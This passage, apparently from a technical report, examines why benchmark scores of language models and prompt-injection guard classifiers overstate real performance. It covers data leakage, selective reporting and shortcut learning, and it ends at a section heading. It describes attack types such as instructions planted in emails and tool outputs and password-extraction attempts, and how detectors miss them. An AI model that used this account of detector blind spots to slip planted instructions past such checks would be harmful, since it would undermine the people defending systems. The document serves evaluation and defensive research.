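Soofi S shows that *M* can be far below 1. The team's software took in the whole of GPQA, so *c* was probably close to 1, but the model answered only 43.4% of GPQA-Diamond, the test's most widely reported subset, correctly. Its score had risen gradually from 32.3% during annealing, the second of three training phases, which concentrated on higher-quality data. In the same phase the model gained 9.0 points on a science and mathematics benchmark and 18.3 on a programming one, so some of the 11-point rise may well have been real progress. A few reworded questions scattered through trillions of words affect a model much less than a labelled prompt affects a small classifier that sees it several times.

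The formula also treats *A* as fixed, although leaked items can help a model with items that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for semantic duplicates, which are reworded items with the same content, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open general model. Duplicates were widespread, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data carefully. Training on a realistic number of them also raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark. In controlled experiments, accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, rose by up to 22 points while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Gains on one programming benchmark did carry over to a second. If training on duplicates improves a model's accuracy on all items built the same way, it will also raise the score on a matched fresh set, and the difference between the public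 and fresh scores will understate how much the leak helped.

### Looking for leaked items

The standard check is n-gram overlap, which breaks every test item into runs of *n* consecutive words and searches the training data for the same runs. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports that after Lambert's discovery, the Skywork team used this method to remove training samples that shared runs of more than seven words with RewardBench. Light editing defeats the check. For example, a 20-word prompt contains 13 runs of eight words, and changing only the eighth and sixteenth words breaks all 13. Prompts shorter than *n* words produce no runs, which matters for guard models because many of their test prompts are short. A smaller *n* would catch more copies but would also flag many harmless stock phrases.

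Another method is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for training texts with embeddings similar to those of the test items. Arena, the organisation behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, showed in 2023 that paraphrased or translated test items could get past both this search and n-gram overlap. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, records of discussions and text generated by other models can all lead a model to the right answer even after a developer has deleted every original question. The Soofi team now screens its training data by n-gram overlap, but that check could easily have missed the reworded and translated GPQA questions. The team's other new rule, a list of the portions of each dataset that its publishers meant for training, would have kept them out.

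Newer tools search more loosely. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduces a search engine that accepts similar words in place of identical ones and can search collections of trillions of words. Its developers list 36 test items from seven benchmarks that only the looser search flagged as leaked, and they checked each by hand. The hand check is necessary because a text on the same subject can resemble a test item without deriving from it. Leaks are even harder to confirm in safety data, because two people who independently write a request for the same forbidden thing may produce near-duplicates, and no search can show whether one copied the other.

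All of these methods need the training data, which most developers of general models do not release. Outsiders have to look for traces in the model's behaviour. Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each next word in a text, which tend to be unusually high if it has trained on that text. But it is hard to know how high they would have been otherwise. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use the model as its own comparison. They place a few other items from the same dataset before a test item and measure how the model's confidence changes. Confidence typically rises on an unseen dataset, because the examples show the model what kind of text to expect. But it may fall if the dataset was in the training data, because the examples disrupt what the model has memorised.

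Researchers can also ask a model for details of a test item that it could know only from memory. One version hides an answer option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing option much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, probably because the other options follow a pattern. Correct guesses are therefore evidence of leakage only when they are more frequent than they would be on new questions of the same type.

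Evidence that a model has seen a test does not show how much this raised its score. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a public test of tax-law reasoning at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.9% of the true-or-false questions correctly and GPT-4.1 85.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro is the newer and stronger model, and would probably have scored higher even on questions that neither had seen. When the models had to translate each case into a formal program that then computed the answer, the link between contamination and accuracy was weak. Some researchers instead treat a drop in scores on questions published after a model's training data ends as a sign of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) re-examine this inference in *Test of Time*.

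Rerunning a test can expose a misreported score but not contamination, because a model trained on the test items will do just as well the second time. Epoch AI, a research group, reruns GPQA and compares its results with the scores developers report.

Few of these behavioural tests work on a small classifier that outputs only a label or a score, because it assigns no probabilities to words and cannot complete a question. The best evidence of contamination in such a model is usually its list of training data. Without one, users may have to infer contamination from the scores. *GuardNet* (2026) draws that inference about protectai-v2, a widely used prompt-injection detector, which reached a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. An F1 of zero means the detector caught none of the harmful prompts. Memorisation may explain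 the perfect score, but it isn't needed to explain the zero. The JailbreakBench prompts ask openly for harmful content, which a detector trained to find planted instructions wouldn't necessarily flag.

### SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent case of leakage in general models involves SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 tasks based on real bug reports. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, writes its own fix, and passes if the project's tests succeed. OpenAI released the test in 2024, after engineers had removed unsuitable tasks from a larger set, and most leading developers then reported their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests, which can lower scores,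 and leaked solutions, which can raise them.

The flawed tests reject correct work, which can make a capable model look worse than it is. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had asked for. If none of the 82 were solvable, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

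Leakage raises scores, and some of the increase can come from the flawed tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but leakage probably added less than that through them, because a strong programmer can sometimes guess what a test expects.

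To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not report what share, so *c* is unknown and nobody can calculate the inflation.

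OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases of leakage and no complete solution reproduced from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. The best models had reached 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. Models may have passed others by a lucky guess or from memory.

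Models may have memorised some test items. OpenAI and Anthropic both attached notes about memorisation to their own SWE-Bench Pro scores, as Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He also cites a 2024 study of two older programming benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that models did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap may be due to common problems being easier.

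### Choosing a model by its public score

A developer can overfit to a test set without training on any of its items. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how this happens in a machine-learning contest. A team submits a model, sees its score on a holdout (test data kept out of training), and changes the model in response. The model then depends on the holdout data, so the usual assurance that the score estimates performance on new data no longer applies. The public score can keep rising while performance on new data does not improve. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can affect a company's internal test set as easily as a public one.

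Guard-model developers make many such choices, including the training run, the threshold and the wording of the instruction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used whichever of two modes scored better on each public test set, which raised the model's headline average by about 4 points without any change to the model. *GuardNet* ranks its detectors by the best F1 that any threshold could give on the test items. This gives every detector an advantage it would not have in use, because an operator has to set the threshold before the messages arrive.

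When developers pick the version of a model that scores best on a public test, chance alone inflates its score somewhat. Suppose twenty versions of a guard model all have a true accuracy of 85%. On 1,000 test items, each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the best of the twenty will score 2.1 points too high on average. On 100 items, it will score 6.7 points too high on average. With a thousand versions, the best would still gain only 3.7 points on 1,000 items. These calculations assume that the versions make independent mistakes, but versions of one model share most of their mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller.

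Choosing parts of a model by their holdout score can inflate that score more than choosing among finished models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could beat 50% on new data. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout. They picked the attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlation reappeared in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, it scored more than 63% on the holdout.

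With 10,000 examples in each half, a random attribute typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the label by chance. One correlation that small is useless, but the researchers had selected hundreds of attributes whose correlations had the same sign in the holdout as in the training half, and together these attributes fitted the holdout well. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper, notes that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the researchers would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

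Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the holdout. The developer submits a question, such as how accurate a given classifier is, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. It also adds a little noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out its exact value. The method rests on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single example can noticeably change the output, so the developer learns almost nothing about individual test items and cannot fit a model to them.

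The number of overfitted results that Thresholdout can catch before the holdout becomes unreliable grows with the square of the holdout's size. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63%, though its answers could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold the researchers had chosen. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the procedure still found a good classifier. The method only works if somebody restricts access to the holdout, so it cannot protect a test set that anyone can download with its labels.

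### What 120 Kaggle contests showed

Adaptive overfitting can be severe in theory, but Roelofs and colleagues found little of it in 120 Kaggle contests. All were classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline.

They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, plotting the public against the private accuracy of every submission. If overfitting had been common, the public scores would have kept improving after the private ones levelled off. In almost every contest the two rose together, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. They then repeated the comparison for the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public test. The results varied more from contest to contest, but the gaps between public and private accuracy stayed small.

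Finally, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap between public and private scores a random division of the test items would produce. Real gaps exceeded this more often than expected by chance. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first attempt, as expected from adaptive overfitting, but on a test set of 200,000 items even a trivial gap is statistically significant. So contestants probably did adapt to the public score, but this made it only slightly less accurate. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against such overfitting.

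The Kaggle finding surprised experts, who had expected heavy reuse of the same test data to cause overfitting, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) covers a narrower question and is consistent with that finding. It measured how often an automated search for a learning algorithm's best settings ends on a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried. In about 60% of searches this did not happen. Repeated cross-validation reduced the problem considerably compared with a single split, because it makes each comparison less noisy.

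Public tests of guard models offer less protection against overfitting than Kaggle did. Kaggle contestants saw one overall score per submission and never the labels, whereas a guard-model developer can read every public prompt the model got wrong and write training examples to fix those errors. The test sets also often have far fewer than 10,000 items; the JailbreakBench pool in *GuardNet* has 200. Guard models usually choose between two answers, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test causes overfitting more easily when there are fewer classes. The Kaggle results therefore make it unlikely that ordinary model selection on a large test produces a gap of tens of points, but they do not rule out a larger effect from training aimed at the known errors on a small test.

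### Reporting only the best result

Developers can also select their best result if a leaderboard lets them enter several models and publish only one score. Chatbot Arena ranks general models by the votes of users, who each compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of their direct comparisons, and one that leads by 38 points wins about 55%.

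Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test several models privately without having to publish the results. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from an academic laboratory. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere had never tested models privately before their study.

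As with the twenty guard models, the bias arises because each score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores is on average higher than a single entry's score, even when all the models are equally good. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The copies were identical, so the 17-point difference was due to chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that difference may be real, but a company that publishes only the higher score also benefits from the part due to chance.

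Private testing also gives companies data, because those whose models appear more often collect more user prompts. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but with different shares of Chatbot Arena conversations. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Chatbot Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Some prompts may have appeared in both the training data and the test, but a model can also improve by learning what Chatbot Arena users typically ask and which answers they prefer, without having seen any test items.

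## Classifiers that recognise the dataset instead of the content

A classifier can also score well on items it wasn't trained on by recognising which dataset they come from. This can happen without any leak or tuning, as long as the harmful and harmless items in the training data come from different sources.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a team wants to train a classifier to detect messages that try to manipulate an AI assistant. Its harmful examples are 1,000 messages from an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and its harmless examples are 1,000 emails from an office archive. Every email has a subject line, and none of the game messages do. The classifier could label every example correctly by recognising manipulation, as the team intended, or by treating any text with a subject line as harmless, but the subject line rule is much easier to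 learn.

Testing on a random split of the data doesn't show which rule the classifier learned. The test items come from the same game and the same archive as the training items, so the subject-line rule gets them all right and the team reports 100% accuracy. The company then connects its assistant to the staff's inboxes. When an email arrives with a planted instruction for the assistant, the classifier passes it because it has a subject line. The classifier also flags a customer's short question about opening hours because the question has no subject line.

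A few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to prevent this. If 50 of the 1,000 emails had contained planted instructions, the subject-line rule would still have classified 1,950 of the 2,000 texts (97.5%) correctly, while missing every harmful email.

The subject line in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means.

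### Earlier cases

Shortcuts can also arise within a single dataset, from the habits of the people who write it. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read a picture caption and wrote one new sentence for each of the three answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. It chose the right answer 67% of the time, even though the answer depends on both sentences, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. For example, workers in a hurry had often written a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". Three of the best models of the time, which read both sentences, scored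 92–93% on the items that this classifier got right and 69–73% on the rest.

The problem remains when language models replace the workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar telltale patterns in sentences that language models wrote for the same task. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on those written by people.

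McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models took the shortcut of assuming that a second sentence followed from the first whenever it reused the first sentence's words. In the training data, 2,158 examples supported this assumption and only 261 contradicted it. They wrote pairs for which the assumption fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that had scored well on the standard test set mostly got fewer than 10% of such pairs right, when guessing would have given 50%.

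*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects similar cases from many fields. One model detected pneumonia on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from how common pneumonia was there.

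Research on malicious Android apps offers the closest parallel to the game and the emails. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. The detection rate fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for the other. Google Play's web address was among the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. This may not explain the whole drop, since malware that gets into Google Play may be better disguised. Accuracy fell by less than three points for each detector, despite the larger fall in detection, because only one app in eleven was malicious.

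### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much safety classifiers benefit from being tested on familiar datasets. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them harmful. The harmful texts include openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or in the output of software tools, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday questions. The classifiers are probes on four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In the main version, a probe's score depends on a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of the user's message, with learned weights.

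Fomin tested the probes by cross-validation, in which every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and by LODO. In LODO, the score for dataset *D*<sub>i</sub> is

LODO<sub>i</sub> = Metric(*f*<sub>−i</sub>, *D*<sub>i</sub>)

where *f*<sub>−i</sub> is a classifier trained on every dataset except *D*<sub>i</sub>, and the metric can be accuracy, detection rate or another measure. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, so LODO required 17 classifiers per language model.

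| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two scores for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, although the paper gives the gap as 16.5.)

The drop in AUC to 0.912 reflects a steep rise in errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a harmful text below a harmless one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, and in about 88 when tested on datasets left out of training (LODO).

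The make-up of the collection makes it easy to score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from. After the merger, six of the 17 datasets contain only harmful texts and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the sizes and label shares that Fomin lists, a classifier that only identified each text's dataset and assigned that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. If it instead scored each text by the share of harmful items in its dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97. A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect attacks.

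Part of the drop under LODO may come from pooling the scores of different probes. The pooled AUC compares harmful texts scored by one probe with harmless texts scored by another. If one probe's scores are all low, its harmful texts can score below another probe's harmless ones, even if it ranks the texts in its held-out dataset perfectly. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so score levels did differ between probes. But some probes also ranked texts poorly within a single dataset. On the six datasets that contain both labels, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

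### Large differences between datasets

Six of the datasets had an official test set, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on other texts from the same dataset with one that was not. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Share harmful (%) | Accuracy, same dataset in training (%) | Accuracy under LODO (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
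| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Mosscap consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and Enron consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so they closely resemble the game and the office archive in the invented example. Every Mosscap item also contains the same system prompt (the operator's instructions to the chatbot), which makes the dataset very easy to recognise. When the probe had not trained on Mosscap, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. When it had not trained on the Enron emails, it flagged 17.4% of them instead of 0.8%. The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the small gaps for deepset and SafeGuard may only reflect differences between the samples.

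Fomin also reports an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless texts, so the problem is not limited to datasets with a single label. Knowing which dataset a text belongs to helps much less there, so these gaps need another explanation. The harmful and harmless texts in a dataset may come from different sources. Its compilers may also have drawn the line between harmful and harmless in their own way, which a classifier can learn only from their examples.

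Results for the same dataset also varied between language models. InjecAgent contains attacks planted in the output of software tools. Without training on InjecAgent, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, even though both had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because one probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B detected only 28.7%. Fomin wrote out the tool calls in each model's own format, so the models did not receive exactly the same text, which may have contributed to the difference.

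### Which features depend on a dataset

To test whether the probes could have relied on the source of a text, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset from the activations. It was right 89.1% of the time on the ordinary activations and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Each number is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

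The 96.6% shows that the information was available, but not that the probes used it. *UNMASK* (2026) likewise distinguishes the cues that correlate with a label in the data from the smaller set that a trained classifier relies on. Emails and password games also differ in content, so any classifier that represents content well can tell them apart.

Fomin therefore looked at what happens to a feature's coefficient when a dataset is left out. Let *w*<sub>j</sub> be the coefficient of feature *j* in a probe trained on everything, and *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> its coefficient in a probe trained without dataset *D*<sub>i</sub>. The retention of the feature is the smallest ratio of the two across all the datasets:

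*r*<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / *w*<sub>j</sub> )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe. Leaving out any one dataset barely changes the coefficient in most cases, but leaving out Mosscap lowers it to 0.3. The feature's retention is 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15, so most of its weight depended on one dataset. A negative retention means the feature counts towards the opposite verdict when a particular dataset is left out.

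Fomin treats a retention below 0.5 as the sign of a shortcut, meaning that a feature loses more than half of its coefficient when a dataset is left out. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) fell below 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. Eight of Llama's 14 responded about as often to harmless texts as to harmful ones. The other six responded much more often to harmful texts, so they looked like good attack detectors until Fomin left out the dataset they depended on. One of them kept only 3% of its coefficient without the jayavibhav dataset.

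The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama-3.1-8B, 14% of the top 50 features would count as shortcuts at a stricter cut-off of 0.3, and 56% would at a looser one of 0.7. Counting the top 200 features instead of the top 50, with the cut-off at 0.5, gives 43%.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If nearly all examples of one kind of attack come from a single dataset, a feature that detects this attack can lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap accounts for 6 of Llama's 14 supposed shortcuts and is by far the larger of the two datasets devoted to extracting passwords, so some of those six features may detect attempts to extract a password rather than the dataset itself.

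### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

If these features caused the gap, deleting them should improve the LODO score. Fomin deleted all 14 from the Llama probe, and the average AUC on the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, so the paper does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The test could also have missed most of the shortcuts, because it covered only the 50 largest of 131,072 features.

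Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO score (points) |
|---|---|
| Deleting 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |
| Training the classifier so that a rival classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Giving texts from large datasets somewhat less weight | −0.5 |
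| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of the methods comes close to closing a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin tuned them only moderately, and the rival-classifier method's results varied a lot from run to run, so better settings may exist.

For Llama-3.1-8B, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Fomin got the worst result by finding the 16 directions in this space that best identify the dataset and removing them from every activation. The LODO score fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. This suggests that the directions carried more than the source of the text, because removing only that information should have left the score unchanged or raised it. Accuracy on single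 datasets changed much more, rising by 21 points on LLMail, a set of emails with planted instructions, and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

The directions that identify the dataset also help to identify attacks. This is expected when many kinds of attack appear in only one or two datasets. For example, a direction that picks out tool outputs will help to recognise both the InjecAgent dataset and attacks planted in tool outputs. No method can separate recognising the dataset from detecting the attacks using these data alone, because they contain too few harmless tool outputs.

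### Changing the style and keeping the content

Rewriting the texts is a more direct test, because it can change style and content separately. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and the probes flagged at least 98.6% of new texts from the harmful dataset. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for a bread recipe. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless texts correctly and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless texts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested. The false alarms must have come mainly from the phrasing, since the rewording kept the meaning the same.

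This is good evidence that shortcuts can cause errors in a safety classifier, but it comes from the setting where shortcuts form most easily, with a single source for each label. Any difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly. Fomin's probes were trained on many sources for each label, which should make any one style less useful for predicting the label.

A classifier can also come to depend on the form in which attacks appear. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested PIGuard, a released prompt-injection detector. Its training data included 1,116 complete items from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in tool outputs.

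The high score on BIPIA may partly reflect contamination, but PIGuard's training data also let Liu test whether training on an attack's wording helps when the attack appears in a different context. The data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short, free-standing prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on the exact wording apparently did not help. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, but it suggests that a leaked attack may do little to raise a test score if the test presents it in another format.

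The most obvious remedy is to add harmless training examples that look like attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that the benefit depends on where the examples come from. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on an ordinary test set but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on other lookalikes made in the same way, but many false alarms on the public prompts remained. More lookalikes didn't help. Shire and Kim did not test adding examples from the public collections, which might well reduce false alarms on those collections.

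Another approach is to design a dataset so that the usual giveaways no longer predict the label. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presents such a dataset, which controls the position of the instruction in the text and the use of words typical of attacks. Its test also includes whole types of attack that are left out of training. This prevents the shortcuts that the designers have thought of, but a classifier may still find others.

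### What LODO can and cannot measure

LODO's main advantage is that anyone who can train a classifier can run it on public datasets, without private data. It exposes weaknesses that a random split misses. Its main drawback is that it requires training one classifier per dataset, which takes minutes for a simple probe but may take too much compute for a large guard model. An outsider cannot apply it to a finished classifier without the means to retrain it.

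In the one study that allows a comparison, holding out whole sources also lowered scores more than separating similar examples did. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,740 Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install in AI agents. On a random split, the best classifier had a macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.932. Keeping each family of similar malicious Skills together in either the training or the test set lowered it only to 0.916, but holding out whole sources lowered it to 0.665. The classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious Skills from unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless Skills came from one source, so holding out that source would also leave the classifier with few harmless examples to learn from.

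The same difficulty affects LODO in general, because leaving out a dataset removes its kind of attack, its topics and its labelling rules along with its style. The probe that missed a fifth of Mosscap's attacks may have relied on the dataset's format when Mosscap was in its training data, or it may have had too few examples of password extraction once Mosscap was left out. These problems call for different remedies but produce the same LODO score. A gap between cross-validation and LODO scores therefore shows that performance depends on having trained on the dataset, but not why.

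LODO results also depend on which datasets the tester includes. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain openly harmful requests and produce similar activations. When Fomin held out one at a time, accuracy on the two averaged 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when Fomin held out both, because the classifier could no longer learn from one how to recognise the other. If all the datasets in a collection are this similar, LODO will make a classifier look better at handling new data than it is. Duplicates across datasets have the same effect, because they leave some test items in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had an exact duplicate in another dataset. LODO can also make a classifier look worse than it is, if the datasets are more unusual than any data it will process in use.

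Sometimes the best unit to hold out is smaller than a whole dataset. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attacks in the tool calls of AI agents. Each task in its main dataset uses its own selection of tools, so the classifier could learn to recognise the tasks. Using only metadata, such as which tools the agent called, it had an AUC of 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when all the test tasks were new. When it could also read the content of the calls, its AUC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. Developers with a single dataset can test for this by holding out tasks, authors or time periods.

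LODO also tests a classifier only on fixed collections of attacks. Real attackers can send a message, see whether it gets through and adjust the next one. A classifier that does well on every held-out dataset may still fail against someone who does this, and Fomin recommends testing separately for such adaptive attacks.

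## When the data in use differ from the test data

A classifier can score well on a public test set without any leak, tuning or shortcut and still do badly in use, because the messages it receives differ from the test items. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### Changed inputs, changed shares and changed labels

The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), may change while the rule for assigning the correct label *y* to an input *x*, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter trained on the email of a group of users and then used for somebody new. Every user receives a different mix of email, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

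The share of each class may also change. Suppose half the messages in a guard model's test set are harmful, and a school uses the model in a homework app where one message in a thousand is harmful. If the mix of messages within each class is the same as in the test set, the detection rate and false positive rate will stay the same, but accuracy and F1 will change for the reasons given earlier for label mix.

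Finally, a label may mean something different in use than it did in the test data. A bank might forbid its chatbot to discuss which shares to buy, while a stockbroker allows it. A customer who asks whether to sell some shares would then break the bank's policy but not the stockbroker's. Here P(*y* | *x*) changes, and nobody could discover this from the messages alone, because they may be identical.

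A company that installs a guard model will often face all of these changes at once. Its users write differently from the test examples, few of them mean harm, and its policy differs slightly from the one the developer had in mind.

### An upper limit on the error

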